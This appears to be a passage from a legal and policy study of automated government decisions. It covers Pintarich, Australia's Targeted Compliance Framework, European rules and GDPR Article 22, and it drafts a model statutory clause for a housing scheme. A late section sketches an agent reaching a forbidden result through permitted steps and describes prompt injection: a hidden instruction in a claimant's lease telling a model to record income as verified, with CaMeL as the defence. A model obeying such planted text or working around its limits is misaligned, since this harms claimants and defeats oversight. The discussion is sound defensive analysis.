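Article 14 is less precise than Article 15, the same law's rule on courts, which reserves to the judge every decision on how to interpret the law, how to weigh facts and evidence, and what order to make. Article 14 has no such list. An Italian official who adopts a system's finding that a claimant lives with a partner may therefore comply with the wording of Article 14, even though that finding determined the result. Public bodies must also meet their duties under Article 14 with their existing staff and money, which leaves little for the extra work of checking.

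Spain, Australia and Italy would handle the withdrawn claim differently. In Spain, a program can close it under a published order. No human decides the case, but the claimant can look up who wrote the rules the program applied. In Australia, a program could close the claim if a statute authorised it to, and the law would attribute the decision to a named office. In Italy, if the program counts as AI, an official would have to adopt the decision herself, though she might approve many closures with little scrutiny.

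### *Pintarich* and the letter nobody read

Joseph Pintarich's dispute with the Australian Taxation Office arose from a situation that none of these statutes covered. In November 2014 he owed the office $1,156,787.72, of which roughly $335,000 was interest. His accountant asked the office to waive all the interest. After telephone conversations with Pintarich and the accountant, the Hobart official typed some details into a computer template, which generated a letter dated 8 December. The letter read, "We agree to accept a lump sum payment of $839,115.43", and described this payout figure as including interest.

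The sum was only slightly more than the tax. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. But the official had not read the letter before it went out, and he could not explain how the sentence about interest had got into it. He had written in his notes that the office would consider the waiver separately. The tax office later treated the letter as a mistake, and in May 2016 it waived only a very small part of the interest.

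Pintarich argued that the office had used up its power in 2014 and could not decide the same request again. All three appeal judges agreed with him that the letter was an offer to settle the whole debt, but two of them still ruled against him. In their view, a decision needs "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" as well as an outward act that expresses it. The official had decided to give Pintarich more time, but neither he nor anyone else had reached a conclusion about the interest.

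The two judges in the majority took this test from a refugee case about when a tribunal member's signed decision became final. Nobody in that case doubted that the member had made up his mind. The judges acknowledged this difference and accepted that the test might not suit every issue. They also accepted that the result might seem unfair, but thought a letter would rarely differ from an official's intentions in this way.

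Justice Kerr, who dissented, doubted that the situation would stay rare as officials and automated systems came to depend on each other. He would have asked whether the official was doing his normal job and whether people outside the agency would take the letter for a decision. He reasoned that an official who dictates a letter and signs the typist's faulty version without reading it has still made a decision, and that using a template should make no difference. Otherwise an agency could disown its letters by pointing to what its staff had privately intended. He also noted that the bank had lent money relying on the letter.

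Kerr has the better argument on incentives. Under the majority's test, a citizen who receives an official letter cannot know whether it binds the agency, because that depends on what an official was thinking. The agency also controls most of the evidence about this, and an official who never reads his letters can disown them more easily than one who does. Still, the case does not establish that people can never rely on an automated letter. Pintarich did not try to add claims based on contract and on his reliance on the letter until the appeal, and the court refused to let him. Kerr agreed with the refusal, although he thought the new claims had some potential merit.

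The High Court declined to hear a further appeal in October 2018, as The Tax Institute (2018) reported, so the ruling stands. Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, saw the ruling as raising the question of whether traditional doctrine still suits automated government. The same test could help or hurt someone who receives a computer-generated demand. She might argue that the demand has no force because nobody decided to make it. But if she wants a court to review it, the agency might reply that there is no decision to review. The majority did not settle that point, since it found the case law on reviewable decisions of little help. The article *Deliberation and automation* argues for a flexible, modern reading of "decision" in the federal statute on judicial review, which would still let her seek review in court.

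### What Australia has changed since

Reform became more urgent because of Robodebt, an automated scheme that wrongly told hundreds of thousands of Australians that they owed the state money. In 2023 a royal commission found the scheme unlawful and recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. The government consulted the public from November 2024 to January 2025, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025). The government asked whether new rules should cover only decisions or also other administrative actions, such as investigating someone. The consultation paper's examples include a system that fills in a decision letter for an official to review and sign. Pintarich's letter was produced in much the same way, but the official did not review it.

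In 2026 the government assigned its Attorney-General to lead work on a framework, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill on 7 September. The bill would regulate automation that other laws authorise but would not itself grant any new power to automate, according to the summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026*. The government was unlikely to support the bill and was still consulting, according to a news report on Chaney's website (2026).

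Parliament has kept adding powers one statute at a time. In August 2026 it passed changes to the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which pays for disabled people's support. The Parliamentary Library's digest of the bill (2026) lists automated administrative decisions among the things the bill would permit. Before its passage, the bill expressly covered cases involving "a state of mind being formed", according to a press summary, Feedbagel's *Australian bill proposes unprecedented automation of discretionary NDIS decisions amid robodebt concerns*. Such a clause would directly address the problem in *Pintarich*, because it would let a program legally supply the conclusion that the Hobart official never reached.

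The bill would also authorise the kind of decision that OPC treats with most suspicion. Santow and Sacher (2026), of the University of Technology Sydney, called it baffling to allow automation in such a sensitive area with so few safeguards. They wanted the bill to specify which decisions are safe to automate. The government did agree to several rounds of amendments (Australian Government, *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)*, 2026).

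A narrower reform takes effect on 10 December 2026. It will require organisations covered by the Privacy Act to disclose in their privacy policies any program that makes, or "substantially shapes", decisions with significant effects on individuals, according to the legal news site Mondaq. That wording covers much of the decision support that would not usually count as a decision. But disclosure gives the program no legal power and would not have made Pintarich's letter binding.

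### Insiders, outsiders and tools in American law

American courts have dealt with the same chain as subdelegation, in which an agency passes on power that Congress gave it. The leading case is *United States Telecom Association v FCC*, which a federal appeals court decided in 2004. The Federal Communications Commission had let state regulators decide where telephone companies must open parts of their networks to competitors. The court ruled this unlawful. It presumed that Congress expects an agency's own staff to exercise the agency's powers, but it would not presume the same for outsiders, even other public bodies. An agency that wants to hand a decision to an outsider must show that Congress authorised it.

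The court was concerned that if an outsider decides, voters and legislators can no longer tell whom to hold accountable, and the outsider may pursue its own aims. It did allow outsiders to gather facts and give advice, provided that the agency itself decides. On this view, a score from a supplier's model could pass as advice, but a benefit refusal that the model issues by itself would be much harder to defend.

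Whether the doctrine applies depends on what an AI system is. Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argued in *Regulating by Robot* (2017) that it is closer to a tool than to a subordinate official or an outside party, and that machine learning can fit comfortably within existing doctrine. An outside company may own the system, but the system itself has no interests, unlike a state regulator, and no business of its own to favour. Someone has to give a learning algorithm a precise mathematical goal, which is often clearer than the instructions Congress gives its agencies. As long as officials choose the goal and remain in charge of the system, they use it much as they would a measuring instrument.

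The argument works best for a model that an agency trains for one task, such as predicting which restaurants need an inspection. It is weaker when a statute sets several goals. If an agency must pay claims quickly and also avoid errors, someone has to decide how many days of delay are acceptable to prevent one wrong refusal, which is a policy choice. Danielle Citron raised a similar concern in *Technological Due Process* (2008), warning that programmers can change the rules when they translate them into code. Ryan Calo and Citron later questioned agencies' use of automation more broadly in *The Automated Administrative State* (2021). Agencies justify their wide powers by their expertise, and that justification weakens if they hand decisions to systems their own staff do not understand.

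General-purpose models, which governments hardly used in 2017, create a further difficulty. The supplier has trained them towards goals it chose and can change their outputs with an update that no official has approved. This makes the supplier seem more like the outsider in the telecoms case than the maker of a thermometer. An agency could reduce the problem by keeping to one version and testing each update before adopting it.

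### Lessons for delegating to AI

In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Caputo (2025) asks what administrative law can teach people who want AI systems to help govern AI, whereas most legal scholars ask how AI affects administrative law. His examples are mostly decisions inside AI companies, such as when a model's abilities should trigger a full safety evaluation, or where to send limited teams of testers.

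The analogy rests on a problem legislatures already face when they give power to agencies that know more than they do and may drift from their purpose. American law requires Congress to state an "intelligible principle" for the agency to follow, and to use very explicit wording before an agency may settle questions of major importance. For AI, this would mean setting narrow tasks and clear goals, and leaving some matters to humans. Caputo suggests that these matters include the military use of autonomous AI and critical thresholds for risk. For the evaluation thresholds, an AI might do the research and propose a figure, which an accountable person would accept or reject.

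Caputo's most practical lesson is about how people can oversee those who know more than they do. A judge may be unable to tell whether a limit on some chemical is correct, but she can check whether the agency considered the evidence and gave its real reasons. Caputo would require AI systems to give reasons too, and to take public comments into account. He hopes that tools for inspecting a model's internal workings might eventually give people better insight into AI systems than they have into human officials.

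The lesson about reasons transfers least well to AI systems. An agency that invents a justification after the fact risks losing in court, and its staff can be questioned about what they knew. A chatbot's reasons may not reflect how it reached its output, so checking only that it gave some is weak oversight. An agency also has its own legal power, which an AI system lacks, so every delegation to a system must be backed by a person or institution that already has the power. Caputo describes his analysis as preliminary, and American doctrine is changing. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended its practice of deferring to agencies' readings of their own statutes, so an agency that reads an old statute as permitting automated decisions can no longer count on a court to accept its view.

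### A model clause

A legislature can settle most of these questions in a few lines. The following invented clause would suit a housing support scheme like the one Marta applied to.

**Section 12. Automated decisions**

(1) The Director of Housing Support may arrange for a computer program under the Director's control to make any decision listed in Schedule 1.

(2) A decision that the program makes under this section is the Director's decision, whether or not any person considered the case.

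(3) A notice issued in the Director's name, on a matter within the Director's powers, binds the Director according to its ordinary meaning, unless the recipient knew or should have known that it contained a mistake.

(4) Before the program makes its first decision, the Director must publish an order naming the offices that specify, operate, supervise and audit it, and the office that answers appeals. The office that audits the program must not build, operate or supervise it.

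(5) No change to the program that could alter a decision takes effect until the Director approves it in writing.

(6) The Director may replace a decision of the program, but may do so to a claimant's disadvantage only on grounds that this Act allows for revising a decision. The claimant may appeal against the replacement.

Subsection (1) states who holds the power and gives the express authority that OPC's guidance requires. It covers only the decisions in the schedule, so the legislature has to consider each one and can leave out those that call for discretion. The word "control" matters when a supplier runs the program, because a Director who cannot stop the program or see its settings does not control it, and its decisions would then lack authority.

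Subsection (2) contains the deeming rule, whose last phrase meets the majority's test in *Pintarich* by removing any need for a mental process. Under the rule, the Director has to defend the program's decision as if she had made it herself, so the rule does not excuse a bad decision.

Subsection (3) covers letters that no official read before they were sent. It applies whether a program made the decision or an official typed a few details into a template, so it protects people in cases that (2) does not cover. The exception follows Kerr's point that nothing had put Pintarich on notice of a mistake. The Director is better placed to check her letters than claimants are to guess what she meant, although a legislature might hesitate over the cost of honouring some errors in claimants' favour.

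The order in subsection (4) draws on article 41 and adds the separation that the Spanish benefits agency's order lacks. A small authority without a spare office to do the audit could name an outside auditor. Subsection (5) addresses the concern about suppliers' updates. It would be hard to apply to a model that the supplier changes without notice, so the Director would have to insist on a fixed version in the contract or choose another product.

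Subsection (6) lets a human correct the program. It also settles how a replacement decision fits with the ordinary rules on review and whether the person affected can appeal against it, both of which OPC tells departments to consider. Without the limit on harmful changes, the Director could escape subsection (3) by honouring a letter and replacing the decision soon afterwards.

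## Setting the limits of what the system may decide

The model clause for housing support lets a program make only the decisions listed in Schedule 1, but the schedule is still blank. Suppose the Director's office receives 10,000 claims a month and wants an AI system to handle some of them. An entry that said only "housing support claims" would cover both Marta's missed appointment and a pensioner's routine renewal. The Director needs a narrower entry before the system starts, because once it is running, her staff may come to treat whatever it does as what the law intended.

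### What the schedule has to cover

The schedule should first state the subject matter, for example new claims and renewals but not appeals. It should also list the outcomes the system may produce, which is easy to forget because a program that can grant a claim can usually refuse one too. A ceiling on the amount limits the cost of a single mistake. A description of the people covered can exclude those whose circumstances don't fit the forms well, such as a claimant who has just left a violent partner.

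The data the system may process also need a limit. When France was preparing its 2018 law on automated decisions, a document of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, listed the safeguards, including a ban on processing data that reveal a person's ethnic origin, political or religious views, or health. A hospital letter like Marta's comes close to that category. An end date is also useful, because the Director must then review the arrangement before renewing it.

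The schedule also needs conditions for passing a case to a person. German tax law has three (Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, 2026, *Germany*). A tax officer takes over if risk software flags the return, if a random check selects it, or if the taxpayer uses a special field on the form to ask for an officer. The software finds only the kinds of anomaly its designers thought of, so the random check is there to catch others. The field lets taxpayers raise problems that the figures do not show.

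Outside tax, German law requires an authority to consider relevant facts that its automatic procedure would miss, but it does not specify how a person should bring them to an official's attention. The Director could settle this with a rule that any claim with a letter attached is taken out of the automatic procedure.

### Rules and discretion

Under Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, reproduced in lexmea's *VwVfG Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, an authority may issue an administrative act entirely by automatic means if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of appreciation. A margin of appreciation is latitude in judging whether a condition is met, such as whether an essay deserves a pass. Courts review such judgments only lightly.

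The section, which dates from 2017, does not authorise any procedure by itself, because the legislature must select each suitable one. It has selected few so far. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer give broadcasting-fee notices and vehicle registration as the main examples. The broadcasting rule, Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*, repeats the ban on discretion and margins of appreciation.

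A ban on discretion does not exclude every hard decision. In German law, courts can fully review how an official applies a phrase like "prevailing public interest", so the official has no discretion, although no simple program could apply the phrase. According to Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, nothing in the legislative history of section 35a supports reading it as excluding such phrases. "Good reason" in Marta's scheme may be a phrase of the same kind. If so, the ban on discretion would not stop a program from deciding her case, and she would be protected only as long as the legislature did not authorise one.

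Conversely, an official may formally have discretion but be unable to use it in practice. For example, a council that is allowed to waive a fee for poor residents might have bound itself, through internal rules, to waive it for everyone below a certain income. German scholars regard this as a borderline case in which automation may be lawful.

Other German laws use looser tests. The code for social benefits permits full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case. This wording adapts more easily as technology improves, but it leaves the benefits office to judge when a case needs an official. Bavaria's digital law of 2022 does not ban full automation of discretionary decisions. It requires authorities to check their algorithms regularly and to offer people advice and hearings offline.

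The consequences of exceeding the system's limits also vary. In Germany, if a program issues a decision without the necessary legal basis, the decision is generally unlawful but not void, so it stands unless someone challenges it. If the decision also required discretion, the defect is substantive, and the decision may be void.

Proposals in the French parliament have addressed both the decisions that may be automated and the algorithms used to make them. One in the Sénat, the upper house, would have confined full automation to applying legal rules strictly to facts whose existence and legal classification were already established on another basis. This demanding test would stop a program from deciding that two flatmates are a couple, even if the law fixed everything that followed from that classification. In the Assemblée nationale, an amendment tied the duty to keep control of an algorithm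 and its changes to being able to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how the algorithm had treated her case. Its stated aim was to prevent automatic decisions by algorithms that the administration can no longer control or explain, such as those based on deep learning.

A group of senators then referred the law to the Conseil constitutionnel (Constitutional Council). Its *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018) allowed automated decisions but limited them because the authority must control and explain them. An algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation cannot be the sole basis of a decision about an individual. An authority could still use a model trained on data if it kept the model fixed, tested it and approved each new version. It would also have to explain the results, which might well rule out a complex neural network.

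Finland accepts only rule-based automation. According to Hirvonen (2023), the government proposed legislation in September 2022 that was limited to rule-based, fully automated decisions. The rules took effect on 1 May 2023, and existing systems had until 31 October 2024 to comply. The transport and communications agency, Traficom, does not use learning AI for automated decisions and leaves any matter that needs case-by-case assessment to an official. Finnish Customs does not automate sanctions.

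A Finnish authority must also adopt a deployment decision for its automated procedure. The Legal Register Centre makes one for each type of matter, explaining why it may use automation and which laws apply. Claims that do not meet the conditions go to a person. The patent and registration office, PRH, has published its deployment decision, so an applicant can compare what the program did with what the office said the program would do. The Spanish order described in the previous section names the offices in charge, but the Finnish document is more useful for finding out where the program has to stop.

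Under the Finnish rules, a draft that an officer approves does not count as an automated decision. An authority could therefore avoid the deployment decision by having an officer approve each draft, even if she reads very little of it.

### Decisions reserved for people

Some scholars want a general principle that certain decisions belong to humans. The Spanish lawyer Juli Ponce Solé calls this a "reserve of humanity" in *The European Union's regulation on artificial intelligence, administrative discretion*. His argument in *Inteligencia artificial, decisiones administrativas discrecionales* (2024) depends partly on the technology. Preprogrammed rules make discretion rigid, but officials with discretion are supposed to stay open to unusual cases. Statistical AI lacks empathy and, in his view, cannot make abductive inferences, which means reasoning from a puzzling fact to its most likely explanation.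 For example, an official who notices that a claimant misses only Thursday appointments might guess that the claimant has dialysis that day.

According to the book review *Noticias de libros* (2025), Ponce Solé would ban fully automating discretionary decisions but let AI support the people who make them, for instance when a council approves an urban plan. The review cites Gallone's 2023 book on the *riserva di umanità* as a sign that the idea also has support in Italy. Italy's Law 132 goes further than Ponce Solé's ban because it reserves rule-bound decisions for people too.

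Alejandro Huergo Lora, the usual opponent in the Spanish debate, considers it perfectly valid for an administration to use algorithmic predictions, among other factors, when it exercises discretion. The two positions are closer than they seem, because a prediction that an official weighs with other factors only supports the official's decision. They disagree about systems that decide alone and do at least as well as an official. Cerrillo-i-Martínez (2026), in *Spain*, thinks no single answer fits every such case.

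Spanish rules do not settle the matter either. Aragon's 2021 law excludes automation where a decision needs subjective criteria. The non-binding national Charter of Digital Rights reserves discretionary decisions for people but allows exceptions with suitable guarantees.

Ponce Solé's points about empathy and inference are the least durable because they depend on what machines cannot do. A current language model can suggest the dialysis explanation in seconds. His other grounds, the right to a hearing and the duty to give reasons, should last longer. A claimant who explains why she missed an appointment wants her explanation considered by someone who can change the outcome and be held to the reasons given.

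Critics of reserving decisions for officials can point out that officials use their discretion inconsistently. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag found that Colombian asylum seekers in Miami had a 5 per cent chance of success before one immigration judge and an 88 per cent chance before another in the same building. A claimant assigned to the harsher judge gains little from knowing that a human made the decision. Public authorities adopt AI partly to reduce this kind of subjective bias, as Ferrari Zumbini (2026) notes in *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process*.

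Inconsistency among officials is a serious objection to reserving decisions for them, and anyone who does so ought to have a plan for reducing it. But clearer rules are usually a better remedy than a model. If the housing authority publishes a rule that a child's stay in hospital always counts as a good reason, every claimant benefits, and a program may then be able to apply the rule. A model trained on past decisions would learn an average of the officials' habits, including bad ones that nobody ever adopted as policy. A uniform system also repeats any mistake in every case it handles, as happened to job seekers in Australia.

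### Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework

Since July 2018, Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework has penalised job seekers who repeatedly miss appointments or other compulsory tasks. The third penalty cancels their income support, and they have to wait four weeks and apply again. An official at Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, first considers whether the job seeker had a reasonable excuse. If the official was not satisfied with the excuse, she recorded the failure and the computer cancelled the payment at once.

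The statute originally said that the Secretary of the employment department "must" cancel the payment at this point. In April 2022, Parliament changed "must" to "may", so officials also had to consider whether cancellation was the right response. For example, a job seeker might have missed a morning appointment but turned up later the same day. Nobody changed the computer system. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found the cancellations unlawful because the system did not allow for the new choice and the officials did not make it themselves.

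A person took part in every one of these cases, but dealt only with the excuse. A schedule that required only "human involvement" would have permitted the whole arrangement. The deeming clause did not make the arrangement lawful, because it did not supply the consideration that the amended statute required. The Ombudsman notes that courts have not yet settled whether an official must exercise every discretion personally, and advises agencies not to automate discretion without independent legal advice.

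The mistake began while the department was preparing the amendment, which it saw as a better description of existing practice. Its policy staff thought the department's lawyers knew how the automation worked, and the lawyers thought the policy staff understood the effect of the new wording. Services Australia asked about the removal of the word "must" and said a meeting on the changes was "critically important". It then accepted the department's assurance that its processes could stay the same. Later quality checks were unlikely to find the error because the staff running them assumed the automation was lawful.

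Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising on something else. The department received draft legal advice in March 2024 but did not pause the cancellations until July. By then it had made 985 unlawful decisions affecting 964 people, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). First Nations people made up 46 per cent of those affected but 16 per cent of people using the employment service. Almost a quarter of those affected had a recorded vulnerability, such as mental illness or homelessness.

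By 1 December 2025, 604 people had received a total of about $873,000 in compensation. The Commonwealth Ombudsman still judged the process unfair, because people who wanted to claim more had to search for old records to prove losses the department had caused. The government announced $44 million for repairs, largely to pay for human decision-makers (The Point, *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report linking stigma against welfare*, 2026).

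The department's Secretary said the discretionary cancellations would stay paused until the necessary safeguards were in place, probably in early 2027 (Duggan, 2026, *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*). Two other parts of the scheme restarted on 26 October 2026, including cancellations for people who do not reconnect with the service within four weeks. Welfare groups had urged the government to drop that plan because of unresolved legal concerns, according to The Point's *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards* (2026). In 2022, Parliament had required a set of digital protections for job seekers, which were still a draft in late October 2026, according to the employment department's web page *Assuring integrity targeted compliance framework* (DEWR).

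The Director can guard against the same mistake by requiring each entry in Schedule 1 to cite the legal provision it applies. If Parliament amends that provision, the entry should lapse until a lawyer and an engineer have together checked the program against the new text.

### Dividing 10,000 claims

The Director expects to automate 6,000 of the 10,000 monthly claims, all of them simple grants. In these cases, state registers confirm the claimant's income and address, nobody disputes who lives in the home, and the claimant has missed no appointments and attached no letter. The system may award only the full amount the claimant asked for, up to €900 a month for six months. The law fixes the outcome, and the facts come from records outside the system, so these grants would meet even the strict test proposed in the Sénat. The claimants also get their money sooner.

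In another 3,000 claims, the system prepares the file and recommends an outcome, but an official decides. Some of these claimants are self-employed and have irregular incomes, some have left out a document, and some appear to earn too much. Marta's claim is also in this group. The system can calculate the amount she would get, but the official has to judge whether her son's stay in hospital was a good reason to miss the appointment. How well officials review these recommendations depends on how the office organises supervision.

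The system may not open the remaining 1,000 files. They include cases of suspected fraud, disputes over whether two people are a couple, claims from people fleeing violence, and any proposal to stop a payment that someone already receives. The system does not even summarise these files, because a summary can steer an official before she has seen the evidence. Some also contain an address that a violent former partner must not discover. People in the most difficult situations may therefore wait longest, so the Director should move some of the staff time she saves on simple grants to their claims.

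These numbers are forecasts, not quotas. If the Director promised her minister 6,000 automated grants every month, her staff would be tempted to loosen the conditions whenever too few simple claims came in.

None of the 6,000 automated decisions is a refusal, although the law might allow some. Finland permits automated negative decisions with a right to administrative review, and an official has nothing to weigh when a claimant earns three times the income limit. The Director excludes refusals mainly because the two kinds of mistake have different consequences. A wrong grant costs the office up to €5,400 over six months, while a wrong refusal can make someone lose their home, and the people least able to appeal are often those who most need the money. A wrong grant can also hurt the claimant if the office later demands the money back, which is one reason for the ceiling and the short term.

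Refusals are also harder to automate well. Matching records can establish that a claimant qualifies, but a missing record does not prove she is ineligible, since the landlord may have forgotten to register the lease or a clerk may have misspelled her name. A claim that fails any condition for an automatic grant therefore goes to an official. So does a proposal to pay less than the claimant asked for, such as a grant reduced by one month, because it is a partial refusal that the system could otherwise treat as a grant.

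### From the schedule to the software

These limits have little effect if the software lets the system ignore them. An instruction to a language model such as "never refuse a claim" is weak protection because the model may not follow it. It is much safer to block refusals with controls in the databases and payment service that the system has to go through.

| Limit in Schedule 1 | Control outside the AI system |
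|---|---|
| Full grants only | The system's account has no command to refuse, reduce or stop a payment |
| At most €900 a month | The payment service blocks any larger amount |
| Approved data only | The account can read the income and address registers, but not letters or health records |
| Excluded claimants | Fixed checks on the form send these claims to officials before the system opens the file |
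| One year | The account expires unless the Director renews it |
| Cases for a person | Any failed check puts the claim in an official's queue |

The payment service should also cap the number of grants the system can award in a day. With 20 working days in a month, 6,000 grants come to 300 a day. A cap of 400 leaves room for busy days and means that the first month's payments for one day's grants can't exceed €360,000. If the system reaches the cap, it stops until an official has found out why.

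The service should log every action it blocks. A single attempt to pay €950 may be an oddity, but 200 attempts in one morning suggest that the system is misreading rents, or that someone has raised the benefit rate and forgotten to raise the cap. Without the log, the office would see only that the cap had worked, and the fault could continue unnoticed in payments below the cap.

Engineers then have to test these controls against the statute itself. Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman could not establish that the employment department's tests did this, because they compared the system with internal business rules. Engineers should also repeat the tests after every change, including repairs. Fixes for two earlier errors in the same system caused another error, which wrongly applied 99 penalties to 73 job seekers.

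### Why agents are harder to confine

Controls of this kind suit a program with a few fixed actions. An agentic system chooses its own steps, and several permitted steps can add up to a forbidden result. If an agent closes Marta's file because her landlord has not replied, she receives nothing, even though the agent never used a command to refuse her claim. The Director would have to limit effects as well as commands, for instance by preventing the agent from closing any file unless a grant has been made, and by having every claim still open after ten days sent to an official. Any spending cap would also have to apply to each claimant's total, because otherwise an agent might split a €1,200 award into two payments of €600.

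An agent that works through an official's login can do everything the official can do. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), South, Marro and colleagues propose giving agents their own credentials, linked to the person who delegated the task. They also suggest translating permissions written in ordinary language into access rules that people can audit. This translation is difficult because an instruction such as "deal with routine claims", which a colleague would understand, doesn't correspond to any setting in a database. Access rules can restrict which registers the agent opens, but it is hard to write a rule that checks whether the agent had a good reason to open one.

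The claimants' documents create another risk. Language models do not reliably separate information from instructions, so someone could hide an instruction in a lease to record the income as verified, an attack called prompt injection. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) addresses this with a system called CaMeL. One model plans the steps from the user's request alone, and another reads the untrusted documents but cannot take any actions. Conventional software tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks uses that the security policy forbids. CaMeL completed 77 per cent of a standard set of test tasks with these security guarantees, compared with 84 per cent for an unprotected system.

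That is a modest drawback given the protection, but an official still has to write the policy, and CaMeL cannot verify that a lease is genuine. For now, the Director could let an agent collect documents for the 3,000 claims that officials decide, provided it has no access to the payment service. The 6,000 simple grants follow the same few steps every time, so a fixed program that her staff can read and test is enough for them.

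## Organising human supervision

The Director of Housing Support has settled which claims the system may grant, which it may only make recommendations on, and which it may not open. She still has to decide when her staff check its work and what they can do about a mistake. Checking every claim before any decision takes effect protects claimants best but takes the most staff. Checking afterwards takes fewer, but by then a family may have lost its flat.

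### Before, during or after the decision

When officials must approve each case, nothing takes effect until one of them has adopted it. The Director uses this method for the 3,000 monthly claims in which the system recommends an outcome. It can stop a mistake before it affects the claimant, and it works best against errors that concern one person, such as a summary that leaves out Marta's hospital letter. Officials are less likely to notice a small fault spread over many files. If the system overstates every income by 3 per cent, each file looks plausible, and nobody sees enough files side by side to spot the pattern.

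The 6,000 simple grants go out without approval, but a duty officer can still have the power to intervene while the program runs. She could halt it if, say, it has made 350 grants by eleven in the morning instead of the usual 100. Covering 20 eight-hour days takes 160 hours a month, although she can do some other work meanwhile. She watches totals, so she will miss a single wrong grant. She also can't prevent what the program did before she noticed a problem. That matters little for a payment the office can correct next month, but a great deal for a letter that has disclosed someone's address.

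Checking a sample of grants later takes less staff time. If staff re-examine 200 randomly chosen grants a month at 12 minutes each, they need 40 hours. If 60 of the 6,000 grants are wrong, the sample has an 87 per cent chance of containing at least one of them. If only six are wrong, the chance falls to 18 per cent. Sampling is therefore likely to catch common faults but not rare ones. The first payment has already gone out by the time staff find an error, so sampling is mainly useful for getting the program repaired.

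Review on request takes the least work because the office acts only when someone objects. It also draws on knowledge that no official has, such as why Marta missed her appointment. But it depends on people noticing the error, understanding the letter and having the confidence to complain, and people rarely complain about receiving too much.

Human review can also come too late for the person affected. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million for suspending and removing drivers' accounts by automated means without adequate human review, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). Drivers whom the company suspected of fraud or customers rated poorly could lose access without warning. The authority's deputy chair said a human should have reviewed these decisions first. A review weeks later might restore a driver's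 account but not the fares he missed. Uber said it would appeal.

A public body can match the form of supervision to the harm a mistake would do. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, as first issued in 2019, set four impact levels based on how severe and lasting a decision's effects were. A system could decide without direct human involvement at the two lower levels, but a human had to make the final decision at the two higher ones. The Director's division of the claims follows similar reasoning.

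### When a recommendation is itself a decision

The timing of human review also has legal consequences. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards.

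Decision support appears to fall outside the article, since a person decides. The EU's highest court, the CJEU, made that much less certain in the SCHUFA case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. It told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

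The Court held that calculating the score could itself be an automated decision. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases, so the score played "a determining role". The judges were concerned about a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, because SCHUFA would not have to explain its logic to OQ and the bank generally lacked the information to do so. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which an organisation can breach even if nobody complains.

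A recommendation in the housing office could meet the same test if officials nearly always follow it. This is less certain than in SCHUFA's case, where the score and the refusal came from separate organisations, because the Director's office both produces the recommendation and makes the decision. But it would be odd if an authority could avoid Article 22 just by doing both itself. The judgment sets no percentage, and a high rate of agreement proves little by itself. Officials may accept 97 per cent of recommendations because 97 per cent are right. How they handle the incorrect ones is more informative, and the office can find that out only by testing the officials.

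The 6,000 automatic grants raise the issue more directly, since Article 22 covers decisions with legal effects whether or not they favour the claimant. The office therefore needs a law that authorises them and protects the people concerned. The Court said such protection includes at least a right to obtain human intervention, to express a view and to challenge the decision. The model clause for housing support lets the Director replace a decision but does not oblige anyone to listen to the claimant first. One more subsection would fix that:

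(7) A person affected by a decision of the program may ask an official to reconsider it. The official must consider what the person says and may replace the decision under subsection (6).

Marta's claim needs particular care because her letter says that her son was in hospital, and Article 22 sets stricter limits on automated decisions that use health data. If an official merely clicks "accept" on her file, the office may have broken both the general rule and the stricter one.

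The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that the change would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. In March 2026 a draft compromise among the member states appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

### The British test of meaningful involvement

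The United Kingdom has already loosened its own version of the GDPR. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, generally lets organisations automate significant decisions. They must inform the person affected, let her make representations and contest the decision, and provide human intervention on request. Tighter conditions remain for health data and other sensitive information. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it.

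The law does not define "meaningful", but it requires anyone applying the test to consider how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person. Ministers can also make regulations, subject to Parliament's approval, about which kinds of review count. A government could use this power to make a cursory review legally sufficient, but that would not help reviewers catch more errors.

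For the intelligence services, the Act uses a weaker test, under which the process need only include an opportunity for a human to accept, reject or influence the decision. A housing office that gave its staff a "reject" button and no time to use it would pass that test, but would probably fail the one for ordinary public bodies.

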